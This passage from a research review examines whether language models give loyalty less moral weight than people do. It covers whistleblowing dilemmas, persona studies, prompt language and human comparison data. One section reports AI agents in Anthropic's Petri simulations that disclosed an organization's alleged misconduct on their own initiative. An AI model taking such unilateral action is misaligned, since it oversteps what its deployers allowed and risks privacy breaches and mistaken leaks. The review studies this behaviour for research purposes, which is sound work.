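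A smaller test on four versions of the open model OLMo suggests that the pattern does not hold for every model. Two versions decided to report much less often (61% and 53%) than they considered reporting right (77% and 84%), and they predicted that people would rarely report (13% and 11%). Another version predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it considered right (58%). The four versions differ in size and in the last stage of their training, and the researchers suggest that this stage affects how far a model's judgments and predictions diverge.

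### Loyalty in the models' reasons

The researchers also used a later version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary to count the moral words in the models' reasons. Loyalty's share of those words rose with closeness and fell with severity, and both changes were largest in the predictions. Reasons for keeping quiet contained a larger share of loyalty words, and reasons for reporting contained a larger share of fairness and authority words.

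This is weaker evidence than the yes-or-no answers. The average reason contained between five and six moral words, of which only 0.9 concerned loyalty, so a single word could change the shares a lot. The loyalty words also include "family" and "company", so a model that merely repeats that the wrongdoer is a family member scores higher on loyalty. This alone may explain some of the rise with closeness.

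"Betrayal" counted as a fairness word, but "betray" counted as a loyalty word. The researchers repeated the analysis with a program that rates whole texts instead of counting words and found the same pattern. This makes a simple counting error less likely, but both analyses used the same reasons, with the same mentions of family.

### The check against human judgments

Four annotators judged 80 of the cases so that the researchers could compare the models' predictions with human answers. All four agreed on 61% of these cases. The models ranked the cases much as the annotators did, with an average correlation of 0.94, but their reporting rates differed from the annotators' by about 25 percentage points on average.

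This check does not show that the predictions are accurate, because the annotators decided whether someone should report each case, while the models predicted whether people do. The paper's ethics statement also describes the annotators as members of the research team, who may have known the expected results, but its main text says the researchers hired them.

### Playing a character

A prompt can also change the weight a model gives to loyalty by assigning the model a persona (a character or background to adopt). Simmons (2022) used the term "moral mimicry" for an early form of this, in which models produced moral reasons that matched the political identity in the prompt.

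Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 15 models from six families, none of them newer than 2025. They used 100 short personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. For each persona, they asked the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire separately, ten times each. They then calculated two quantities:

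```
robustness     = 1 / (average standard deviation over the ten
                      repeats for one persona and one item)

susceptibility = standard deviation of the personas' average
                 answers to one item, averaged over the items
```

A model has high robustness if it gives nearly the same answer every time it plays the same character, and high susceptibility if its answers vary greatly between characters. The next table shows both kinds of variation for the six loyalty items, on the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale. The first column of figures is 1 divided by the published robustness, so a small number means stable answers.

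| Model | Variation between repeats | Variation between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

In all 15 models, loyalty answers varied more between personas than between repeats, from about twice as much in DeepSeek V3 to nearly 100 times as much in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the differences between personas. This is good evidence for the third view, but Costa and colleagues only repeated the items without rewording them, and they ran the models at a setting that makes them pick their most probable answer almost every time.

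Personas changed loyalty scores more than fairness scores in all 15 models, and more than care scores in 14. This may be partly because care and fairness scores start near the top of the scale and have less room to rise.

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to the later stages of training, because models from the same company are similarly robust. They attribute susceptibility mainly to the text that models first learn from. They didn't compare any model before and after the later training, so these explanations remain guesses. High robustness also doesn't necessarily reflect firm moral views. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, which looks more like a stock reply.

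The study gives full scores for three personas, which the researchers chose because they change the scores a lot. One is a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray, one is a traditionalist who believes that Christmas belongs only in December, and one is a statistician who is wary of misinterpreting a technique for simplifying data. The scores are averages across the models:

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Rank of loyalty |
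|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 4 |
| Football fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 1 |
| Traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4 |
| Statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 4 |

A persona can change the loyalty score a great deal without changing loyalty's rank among the foundations. The traditionalist persona scores 1.43 points higher on loyalty than the models do without a persona, but loyalty still ranks fourth because authority and sanctity rise even more. Only the football fan persona ranks loyalty first, narrowly ahead of fairness.

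It is also unclear what these scores measure. When a model plays a football fan, its answers reflect a prediction of what such a fan would believe, so the scores don't show that the model itself has come to value loyalty more. The distinction may not matter much to a user who talks to the model in that role, since the user gets the fan's answers either way.

### National pride and cultural personas

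Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, built their personas more systematically. They took ten traits, including religiosity, trust in other people and national pride, from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. Combining every level of every trait gave 93,312 profiles. The researchers had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B write a persona for each profile and then answer the MFQ-2 as that persona.

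| Persona's national pride | Average loyalty (1–5) | Personas scoring 4 or more on loyalty | Average authority (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not proud at all | 2.77 | 1% | 3.77 |
| Not very proud | 3.03 | 4% | 3.83 |
| Somewhat proud | 3.83 | 47% | 3.97 |
| Very proud | 4.61 | 92% | 4.27 |

Each level of pride occurs equally often with every combination of the other nine traits, so the trend can't be explained by proud personas also being more religious, for example. Loyalty scores for the most and least proud personas differ by 1.84 points, slightly more than the difference between Japan and Egypt in Atari and colleagues' survey of people. Pride raised authority scores by only 0.50, which suggests that the model does more than make proud personas generally conservative.

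Greco and colleagues also searched for the traits that best predicted each foundation's score. In all 50 runs, the search selected only national pride for loyalty. When they repeated the study with two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the search again selected pride for loyalty.

The design creates much of the link between a persona's national pride and its loyalty score. Each persona's description includes how proud the person is of their country, and three of the six loyalty items in the MFQ-2 are about country. To get a high score, the model mostly has to repeat information in the prompt. A stronger test would use only the item about the loyalty of a sports team's members, to see whether pride in one's country affects loyalty to anything else.

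### The language of the prompt

The language a user writes in might change a model's answer even when the model is given no persona. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave six models the same stories in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how acceptable a person's act was.

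Three of the stories set loyalty against honesty. In one, a person learns that a close friend has made a significant error at work and keeps quiet at the friend's request, although the organization's rules require disclosure. In another, a person keeps a friend's secret from someone the friend has hurt. In the third, a person knows something important about a friend's romantic partner and decides not to tell the friend.

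Powdthavee used these stories, and six others about private lies and fair shares, only as controls because the right answers don't depend on whether courts and officials do their jobs. The analysis pools all nine stories, so it doesn't show whether loyalty counts for more in Bengali than in Danish.

The evidence suggests that any difference between languages is small. In the first of the two studies, which collected 48,128 ratings, language explained less than 0.2% of the variation across all the stories. For the control stories, the standard deviation between languages averaged 0.20 points. With Mandarin prompts, DeepSeek rated the acts in the control stories as more acceptable than Western models did (2.12 against 1.79), but this difference disappeared in the second study.

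Three other stories are closer to the whistleblower's dilemma. An employee reports financial fraud to an outside authority, a worker tells a journalist about hidden safety violations, and an employee reports a senior colleague. In one version, the story makes clear that the usual channels don't work or that the person will suffer for speaking up. In the other, the outcome is uncertain. The ratings differed more between languages when it was uncertain:

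| Story | Variation between languages, failings stated | Variation between languages, outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Safety violations | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Colleague's misconduct | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Powdthavee reports that, in the uncertain versions, the models found this behaviour markedly less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. "Markedly" seems too strong, since the three whistleblowing stories ranked only 10th, 11th and 12th out of 15 for how much the ratings differed between languages. The difference between the two versions across all 15 stories was also not statistically significant at the planned threshold.

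Powdthavee suggests that languages carry traces of their speakers' experience with institutions, and that safety training suppresses these traces when a prompt openly mentions an institutional failure. A simpler explanation is that the first version includes a fact that the models otherwise have to infer, and their inferences differ somewhat between languages.

### Agents that report the organization they work for

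All the results so far come from models answering questions. An agent, a model that can use tools such as email, could report someone. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave in simulated scenarios. Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and the behaviours it brought out included whistleblowing. According to The Decoder, the models worked as autonomous agents inside fictional organizations and came across information about alleged misconduct. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they saw "multiple instances" of models trying to disclose such information on their own initiative.

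Some models will therefore act against the organization that deploys them, at least in a simulation. It is much harder to tell how much loyalty restrains the others. An agent's silence may result from loyalty, but also from uncertain evidence, privacy considerations or a failure to notice the misconduct. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes Anthropic's objections to whistleblowing by current systems. These concern privacy and leaks caused by "confused attempts", and don't depend on the agent owing its employer anything.

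These tests also don't show whether a model's actions match its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested both by Anthropic and in the whistleblower study with strangers, friends and relatives, but saying yes to "Do you report it?" about a burglar is very different from sending an employer's files to a regulator. To compare answers with actions, researchers would have to give a model the same case twice, once as a question and once as a task in which it has the means to report. They could run the task in Petri, which Anthropic has used in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

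Any rules on whistleblowing by AI agents would have to define what an agent owes the organization that deploys it. The studies of friends and relatives offer little guidance on this, because an agent's obligations to that organization are very different from a witness's obligations to a brother.

### Telling sensitivity from instability

A model is not unstable just because its judgment changes when a morally relevant fact changes, and on most views of loyalty it is relevant that the wrongdoer is the witness's brother. The language of the prompt is a harder case, because it is morally irrelevant in itself but may lead a model to assume different facts.

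Researchers can test whether different factual assumptions explain a model's different answers across languages by stating the facts in the prompt. Suppose a model judges whistleblowing differently in Danish and Bengali because it makes different assumptions about how employers treat people who complain. Its answers should converge once the prompt says what the employer will do. The ratings of the three whistleblowing stories moved closer together in this way. If the answers still differ when the prompt states every relevant fact, the model is responding to the language itself, which is harder to defend.

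Even when a detail is relevant, its effect has to be larger than the effect of irrelevant changes. Suppose a model reports a stranger in 90 of 100 versions of a case and a brother in 60. This 30-point gap is probably a response to the relationship if swapping "yes" and "no" changes the rates by three points, but it is very weak evidence of one if the swap changes them by 35. The whistleblower study did not swap the answers, and it pooled its different wordings. It also reports that each model answered each prompt three times in the main text, but once in the appendix. Its best evidence that the answers are stable is that closeness and severity each shifted them in the same direction in all six models, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise.

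It also matters whether researchers predicted the change. The human studies had already suggested that closeness would reduce reporting, so the model results could have contradicted that prediction. Persona effects are easy to explain afterwards. A football fan's high loyalty score makes sense, but hardly anyone would have predicted that a statistician's caution about a data technique would lower loyalty by 0.9 points and care by 1.2. The models may be drawing on a stereotype of sceptical people as cold. If so, their answers are systematic and would probably recur if the test were repeated, but they depend on a detail irrelevant to what anyone owes their group.

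## Do the tests measure loyalty?

The claim that models rank loyalty low assumes that the options they reject represent loyalty and that the wrongs they treat as minor represent disloyalty. Someone who thinks the weight of loyalty depends on context can object that the tests mostly concern countries, companies and cover-ups, and that the same models might favor standing by a friend in trouble. Psychologists have a similar dispute about loyalty in people.

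### Loyalty to groups or to friends

Moral foundations theory explains loyalty as an adaptation for holding groups together, and it treats patriotism as one of loyalty's main virtues. Murray, Carmona Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Loyalty From a Personal Point of View*, asked what ordinary people mean by the word. They ran seven studies with 1,984 participants in Colombia and the United States. In the first, participants listed features of loyalty. In the second, participants rated how central each feature is, with 4 as the neutral point. Murray and Carmona's *Supplementary file for "Loyalty from a personal point of view"* gives the ratings, including these:

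| Feature | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to defend you | 6.37 | 5.81 |
| Keeps promises | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| Trustworthiness | 6.16 | 6.41 |
| Keeps secrets | 5.73 | 5.99 |
| Honesty | 5.60 | 6.34 |
| Willing to sacrifice | 5.47 | 4.92 |
| Patriotism | 3.18 | 4.32 |

US participants gave their highest ratings to "not betraying you" (6.55), "having your back" (6.51) and "being there for you" (6.45). Nobody in either country listed patriotism. The researchers added it to the second study because of its place in moral foundations theory. US participants rated it below intelligence as a sign of loyalty, and in Colombia only religiosity was rated lower than patriotism.

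The MFQ-2, by contrast, has three items about country and none about friends or family, and its country items dominate the loyalty score. When Murray and Carmona looked for features that people rated in similar ways in the US ratings, patriotism grouped with obedience, while defending someone and standing by them formed a separate group. A high loyalty score on the questionnaire may therefore reflect respect for authority as much as what most Americans call loyalty.

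Moral foundations theorists can reasonably reply that their theory is about intuitions, and that a study of what a word means is only indirect evidence about those. A man might be furious at a traitor to his country even if he thinks only of his friends when asked to describe loyalty. But this reply doesn't help much with interpreting a model's score. If people can be loyal to their friends without being loyal to their nation, or the reverse, then a test of one kind of loyalty is weak evidence about the other in models.

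### One foundation, several or none

Other psychologists doubt that loyalty is a single foundation. In the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules solve different problems of living together. Duties to relatives solve one problem, duties to one's group another, and returning favours a third. Standing by a brother, a regiment and a business partner would then be three kinds of behaviour with separate origins, and there would be no reason to expect a person or a model to value them equally. Haidt and Joseph's 2004 essay was closer to this view than later moral foundations theory is, because it derived loyalty to friends from reciprocity and loyalty to chiefs from hierarchy.

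According to the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act as wrong to the extent that they see someone harming a vulnerable victim. They judge betrayal as wrong because they see it as hurting the person or group betrayed. If a language model rates a disloyal act as only slightly wrong, the rating might therefore reflect a low estimate of the harm done rather than a lower weight on loyalty than people give it.

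Moral foundations theorists answer that people condemn acts even when nobody gets hurt. In earlier research, Haidt used a story about a woman who cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Defenders of the harm view reply that people who condemn such acts usually see a victim, such as the nation or its soldiers. Survey scores do not settle the matter. Atari and colleagues found almost no connection between Americans' scores on care and their scores on the binding foundations, which is hard to explain if all moral concern is concern about harm. In most other nations in their data, however, all the foundations formed one cluster.

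The theory's proponents can also accommodate some of these objections, because they treat the list of foundations as open and have already split fairness in two. They could similarly split loyalty into loyalty to kin, to friends and to nation, but then no test discussed here would produce a score for loyalty as a whole.

### Three definitions and their items

The researchers who test language models do not agree on a definition either:

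| Study | What counts as loyalty |
|---|---|
| Jotautaitė and colleagues | Loyalty to groups such as family, community or nation, self-sacrifice and patriotism |
| Yuan and colleagues | Commitment to an individual, an organization or a set of ideologies |
| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Prioritizing and protecting the people in one's inner circle |

Keeping a brother's secret fits all three definitions. Refusing to buy foreign goods fits the first, and perhaps the second if patriotism is an ideology, but not the third. Sticking with a political doctrine after one's friends have all abandoned it fits only the second.

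The definition by Wasson and colleagues is the closest to what Murray's participants described, but their items do not match it. Two of the six loyalty vignettes are about the nation, with the ambassador who mocks Americans and the general who shuns American products. The other four describe the employee who jokes with competitors, a coach who celebrates with the team that has just beaten his, a mayor who calls the neighbouring town much better, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Only the last involves anyone's inner circle in the ordinary sense. Even the researchers' own example of a loyalty violation, damage to an ally's tank, is about a military alliance.

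Their results therefore show how GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 judge people who are rude about their country, employer or team, but provide very little evidence of how these models would weigh loyalty to a friend.

### What the loyal option costs other people

The forced-choice dilemmas include more personal cases, but in the published examples the loyal option also withholds information from people who would want it. In the software manager's dilemma from Jotautaitė and colleagues, the security flaw could expose customers' personal data. The loyal option is to deal with the flaw internally first. The care option is to warn customers at once, and the fairness option is to publish a report and compensate people who lose money.

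A model could reject the loyal option here because customers may lose their data while they wait, even if it gives colleagues considerable weight. The manager could warn the customers and still work loyally with his team all night, but the test does not offer that combination. Someone who believes a company owes its customers loyalty might even choose the caring option for that reason.

Yuan and colleagues' dilemma about the cheating brother has a different problem. The scenario describes a choice between telling his wife and protecting him, but neither action involves telling her. The action that counts as truth is only to urge him to confess, and the good consequence of staying silent out of loyalty is that he never learns his sister knew.

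Confronting her brother is fairly loyal by the standards of Murray's US participants. She doesn't lie to him or talk behind his back, and they gave high ratings to not lying to a person (5.98) and not talking behind their back (6.25). They rated not cheating on a romantic partner even higher (6.40), so the supposedly loyal action protects someone who is being disloyal himself. The wife is also part of the family. Many loyal sisters would talk to their brother first, and this test would count them all as choosing truth over loyalty.

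The other dilemmas also set loyalty against truth by design, because Yuan and colleagues asked the generating models for dilemmas between the two. In life, loyalty and honesty often go together. About 42% of Murray's US participants and 63% of the Colombians mentioned honesty when they described loyalty. Murray and Carmona report that 33% of Colombians, but only 10% of Americans, mentioned loyalty when they described honesty. The two values conflict most clearly over secrets. US participants rated keeping secrets as a good sign of loyalty (5.73) and a poor sign of honesty (3.28).

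Hildreth's dissertation, *The Moral Psychology of Loyalty*, reports 11 studies and finds that loyalty can make people more honest. In two laboratory studies, people loyal to a group cheated less, even though cheating would have benefited the group. Later studies found that this effect depends on competition, and that loyalty can also lead people to do wrong when its goals are clear and conflict with other ethical concerns. Nearly all the dilemmas given to models are of this last kind. They measure what a model does when loyalty requires silence, and they leave out all the cases in which a loyal person tells the truth even though it hurts him.

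These items are still useful, because a model that nearly always chooses disclosure is unlikely to help someone hide wrongdoing for the sake of friendship. But to measure how much loyalty itself affects a model's answers, researchers would have to keep the concealment the same and change only the relationship. If a model advises keeping a brother's secret more often than a stranger's identical secret, the difference is a response to loyalty. The study of strangers, friends and relatives used roughly this design, so it measures loyalty better than the dilemmas do, although closeness had little effect on its models' judgments of what was right.

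Another useful test would be a dilemma in which the loyal option has drawbacks only for the person who chooses it, such as visiting a disgraced friend whom everyone else has abandoned. Advising against the visit would be much clearer evidence that a model gives loyalty little weight than refusing to hide a data leak.

### Dilemmas written and graded by models

Human checks on these dilemmas were limited. Yuan and colleagues collected 1,840 responses from the two models that generated the dilemmas and kept the 1,730 that followed the required format and mentioned both values in the explanation. They did not require anyone to confirm that the two actions represented truth and loyalty.

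With help from moral psychologists, Jotautaitė and colleagues wrote 14 rules for the dilemmas, one of which requires special accuracy in the sanctity, loyalty and liberty options. They used GPT-4o to write more than 2,500 dilemmas and then to grade them on 20 questions. One author graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand, and GPT-4o's grades matched in over 92% of cases.

A model that writes weak loyal options may also fail to notice that they are weak. For instance, the loyal option in the data-leak example ends by mentioning "commitment and solidarity with the company", which breaks the rules against using words directly related to the foundations and against explaining the choice. The grading questions cover whether a well-informed person would find all the options equally convincing, but the researchers don't report those answers separately.

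Models accepted loyalty least often, and the smaller number of dilemmas that represent it well (821 of 1,079) does not explain why. Liberty (806) and sanctity (803) had even lower counts, but models accepted both more often.

The other 258 dilemmas would have had the largest effect if a model had rejected the loyal action in every one of them. Its acceptance rate in the 821 good dilemmas would then be its overall rate multiplied by 1,079/821, or about 1.31. For Claude 3.5, this would raise loyalty from 37% to 49%, still far below the 69% for authority, its next-lowest foundation. Loyalty would stay last in all nine models, although for GPT-4 it would trail fairness by only half a point.

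The main problem is therefore probably not that the options represent loyalty poorly. An option can represent loyalty well and still be the one that leaves customers in danger, and counting how many options represent loyalty well doesn't correct for that.

### Disloyal acts that hardly anyone minds

The moral foundations vignettes avoid this problem, because each is meant to breach only one foundation. Their weakness is that the disloyal acts are mild. In every one of the six blocks that Wasson and colleagues used, people had rated the loyalty violation as the least wrong of the seven:

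| Block | Loyalty | Physical care | Next-lowest principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Authority and liberty, 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | Authority, 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | Authority, 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | Authority, 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | Authority, 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | Liberty, 1.9 |

These are average ratings of wrongness on a five-point scale, from about 30 people per vignette. A model that had no opinion about loyalty itself, and judged each act as severely as these people did, would put loyalty last in every block. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always put it last or second to last. Their rankings could come from a low regard for loyalty, but we would also expect them from a model that thinks deliberately running over a squirrel is worse than disloyally sponsoring a bake sale.

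Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings may reflect the severity of an act, the principle it violates, or both, and that they did not check whether the models agreed with the human labels.

Researchers could reduce the problem without writing any new vignettes, by choosing acts of similar severity from different blocks. The following seven all have ratings between 2.6 and 2.9:

| Principle | Act | Rating |
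|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | An ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans | 2.8 |
| Authority | A staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech | 2.8 |
| Physical care | A teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep | 2.7 |
| Emotional care | A girl laughs on realizing that her friend's father is the janitor | 2.9 |
| Fairness | Someone cheats strangers at a card game | 2.6 |
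| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party | 2.9 |
| Sanctity | A man in a bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink | 2.6 |

If a model still put the ambassador last in this set, severity would be a much less likely explanation. But one set is too small to prove much, and a model might rate severity differently from the people who rated the vignettes.

The loyalty vignettes are mild partly because they leave out the worst betrayals by design. Selling a comrade's position to the enemy is a terrible act of disloyalty, but it also gets the comrade killed, so it cannot serve as a vignette about loyalty alone. The remaining vignettes mostly describe tactlessness. One could object that matching disloyalty and cruelty for seriousness removes a real difference if disloyalty is usually less serious, but the mildness of these vignettes is not good evidence that it is.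 Gray and Schein would expect the vignettes to seem mild, since on their view an act without a victim should not seem very wrong.

### The Moral Composition Arena

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had ten language models choose the morally better of two people, in a test they call the Moral Composition Arena. Loyalty had the second-highest average Elo rating, after authority, and loyalty rated above care in eight of the ten models.

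The arena contains 229 acts, of which 63 concern care, 53 fairness, 41 authority, 36 loyalty and 36 sanctity. They come from four sources: 94 moral foundations vignettes, 31 vignettes from another study of moral judgment, 24 events that people reported from everyday life, and 80 extreme acts that the researchers added. Each description begins with a neutral phrase such as "A person who".

The average gap between loyalty and care is only 15 points, which gives a loyalty act about a 52% chance of beating a care act. Each model made about 1,717 choices, or roughly 15 comparisons per act. One win between evenly rated acts moves a rating by 16 points, so the rating of any single act is very uncertain. Averaging over dozens of acts reduces this uncertainty. By a rough calculation, random variation in the models' choices leaves an error of about 10 points in one model's gap and about 3 points in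 the ten-model average, so the average gap is probably too large to be explained by that variation.

The choice of acts is a bigger problem. Good acts win more often than bad ones, so a foundation's average depends on what share of its acts are good. Suppose a model has no preference between loyalty and care and rates every good act at 1,200 and every bad act at 800. If 19 of the 36 loyalty acts are good, loyalty averages 1,011. If 31 of the 63 care acts are good, care averages 997. These invented numbers reproduce almost the whole gap, even though the model doesn't value loyalty more.

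Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that the mix of good and bad acts affects the ranking. They picked 20 of the acts, one for each foundation at each of four levels: extreme wrong, minor wrong, minor virtue and extreme virtue. With the same number of good and bad acts for every foundation, the ranking changes completely. The table shows each foundation's average rank across the ten models, where 1 is the highest.

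| Foundation | All 229 acts | 20 selected acts | People described by two acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fairness | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Loyalty | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Authority | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Sanctity | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With the selected acts, care comes first in every model and authority drops from near the top to near the bottom. We should not trust this ranking either, because the acts at the same level are not equally serious:

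| Level | Care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme wrong | Throws a cat across the room for scratching the furniture | Recruits friends and family into a fraud and takes a cut of their losses |
| Minor wrong | Makes fun of a sibling whose partner has left | Sings a rival school's fight song as a college president |
| Minor virtue | Gives a homeless person a spare sandwich | Reads tributes to veterans on Memorial Day |
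| Extreme virtue | Pulls a stranger and a baby from a burning vehicle | Issues thousands of protective documents to persecuted people and stops deportation transports |

The worst act for authority is a member of the clergy sexually abusing children for years, while the worst for care is throwing a cat. Authority's average will therefore be lower than care's, however much weight a model gives authority. The extreme loyalty virtue seems to have little to do with loyalty, since a person who rescues thousands of persecuted people is protecting the vulnerable and may be defying his own government to do it.

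Three annotators labelled the acts without seeing the original labels. The majority agreed with the original foundation for 198 of the 229 acts (86.5%), and their median rating of intensity matched the original for 207 (90.4%). These are good results overall, but Zhang and colleagues do not break them down by foundation. There are only 36 loyalty acts, so if even a third of the 31 foundation mismatches were among them, the loyalty average would be affected considerably.

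### Loyalty in combination with other acts

The arena is mainly meant to test how models judge a person who has done more than one thing. Zhang and colleagues combined the 20 selected acts into 160 descriptions of people, each with two acts from different foundations, and asked each model for 1,200 further comparisons. The sum of the two acts' ratings predicted 73% of the variance between people, but extreme acts counted for more than this sum suggests. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored an average of 35 points higher than people with two minor virtues, although the summed act ratings of the two groups were nearly equal.

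In this part of the test, loyalty tied with care for the highest average rank. The researchers also estimated exchange rates between foundations. When a person's two acts concerned loyalty and care, moving the loyalty act up one level had about the same effect as moving the care act up 1.57 levels. Read literally, this means loyalty counts for more than care.

A simpler explanation is the difference in range between the loyalty acts and the care acts. The four loyalty acts range from defrauding one's family to saving thousands of people from deportation, while the care acts range from throwing a cat to saving two people from a fire. One step on the loyalty scale is probably a bigger moral difference than one step on the care scale, so it should have a bigger effect. Zhang and colleagues call the exchange rates exploratory and warn that they depend on the selected acts. After they account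 for each act's own rating, a small bonus for loyalty remains, but it is based on the same four acts and could come from how models treat heroic rescues.

The arena therefore gives little reason to think that recent models put loyalty above care, and no support for the claim that they put it last. The researchers have released the acts, labels and model choices, so others could limit the comparison to acts that the annotators placed at the same level. If models regularly judged someone who did something slightly disloyal to be a better person than someone who did something slightly unkind, that would suggest that they treat disloyalty as the lesser wrong. If they also favored loyal acts over caring acts of similar size, that would suggest that they admire loyalty more.

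### Judging loyalty and being loyal

None of these four tests measures whether a model is loyal to anyone. Wasson and colleagues ask the model which of two situations is morally worse, and Zhang and colleagues ask which of two people is better, so both measure judgments of other people. Yuan and colleagues measure advice by asking which action the model would recommend to the person in the story. Jotautaitė and colleagues come closest to measuring loyalty, because their scenarios are in the first person and the model chooses what to do, but the "I" in the story is a human manager with a human team.

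A model could judge traitors harshly without having any allegiance of its own, just as a football referee can admire players who stand by their teammates without being loyal to either team. A model could also treat disloyalty as trivial and still protect the confidences of the company that deploys it. Whether it protects them might depend much more on its instructions than on its view of ambassadors who make jokes about their country.

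A model's own allegiance would be to its user, the company that deploys it or the company that trained it, and these allegiances can conflict. Giving a model the same case as a question and as a task would help measure this allegiance. A model might advise a human accountant to report a client's false invoices, yet say nothing when it finds them while doing the accounts itself. It would then be treating its own obligations differently from other people's, and none of the four tests would show this.

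## Do models value loyalty less than people do?

A model that ranks loyalty low may still value it as much as people do, because people might rank it just as low. Suppose people rate a disloyal act 2.0 for wrongness and a cruel one 3.0. A model that gives the same ratings matches people exactly, while one that rates the acts 1.2 and 3.0 has the same ranking but rates disloyalty as much less wrong than people do. To tell these cases apart, researchers need people's answers to the same questions, which they have for the moral foundations vignettes.

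### Where people rank loyalty

People also find the disloyal acts in the vignettes the least wrong. In the original ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, loyalty had the lowest average of the six foundations, at 2.0 ("somewhat wrong"), and sanctity had the highest, at 2.8.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* reports that most participants in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, who chose between violations, ranked loyalty violations last and physical care violations first. Four of the five language models did the same after averaging. The human study had 28 participants, so "most" could mean as few as 15. Its data also best fitted the idea that each person has several rankings and switches between them from choice to choice, so someone who usually ranks loyalty last may not always do so.

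A much larger survey had a similar result. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse. In both countries, people judged loyalty and authority violations milder on average than care, fairness and sanctity violations. Conservatives put somewhat more weight on loyalty than liberals did, but they too judged disloyalty much milder than cruelty or cheating. The foundation an act violated explained only 31% of the differences in severity between vignettes in the United States and 38% in Britain, so the particular act mattered more than its category.

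People already rank loyalty last in these vignettes, and a model can't rank it any lower, so a ranking can't show that a model cares less about loyalty than people do. Researchers have to compare levels of concern to find such a gap.

### The gap in wrongness ratings

Kirgis averaged the differences between the models' ratings and people's for each of the six companies on each foundation. The difference was largest for loyalty. The models rated disloyal acts as less wrong than people did, and OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. On average, the models were also more lenient on authority and sanctity, and harsher on care, fairness and liberty.

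Some of the loyalty gap could come from how models use the rating scale. Each human figure averages about 30 people who disagree with each other, which keeps it away from the extremes, while a model may give nearly the same rating every time. If models exaggerate the differences that people see, they will rate severe acts as more severe than people do and mild acts as milder. This would lower their ratings of the loyalty acts, which are the mildest. Ratings of harmless oddities, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, fit this explanation, since people rated them 0.2 on average and most companies' models rated them about 0. However, exaggeration can't explain the sanctity results, because people rated those acts the most severe and the models still rated them lower than people did.

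A fairer test would compare acts that people find equally wrong. People rate the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year at 2.0. They rate a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, a violation of liberty, at 1.9. If models rate the father about as harshly as people do but the employee much less harshly, the gap is specific to loyalty rather than common to mild acts. Kirgis has published the study's code, so other researchers could run this comparison fairly easily.

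### Who the people were

Kirgis wrongly calls the human sample nationally representative of US adults. The psychologists who wrote the vignettes recruited 616 people in three waves from an online panel run by Qualtrics. They accepted only people aged 18 to 40 and balanced the sample to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. They screened out anyone who failed an attention check. Each participant rated 14 to 16 vignettes.

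The small number of raters per vignette adds little error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, an average of 30 ratings is typically off by about 0.2 points, and the average for all 16 loyalty vignettes in the full set by about 0.05. The age limit matters more. The gap between models and US adults would be larger than Kirgis found if Americans over 40 condemn disloyalty more than younger ones do, and smaller if they condemn it less.

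The vignettes also cover only a narrow part of loyalty. The psychologists settled on three guidelines for a loyalty violation: it happens in public and threatens the group's reputation, it involves a rival group, and the person is a recognizable member or spokesperson of their own group. They acknowledge that this is narrower than usual. The gap therefore mostly shows that models judge someone less harshly than people do for embarrassing their own group in front of outsiders.

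The gap is much smaller in a comparison based on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In their study of personas, Costa and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 15 models without a persona. The table compares those scores with the averages for politically moderate Americans printed on the questionnaire, converted to the same 0-to-5 scale.

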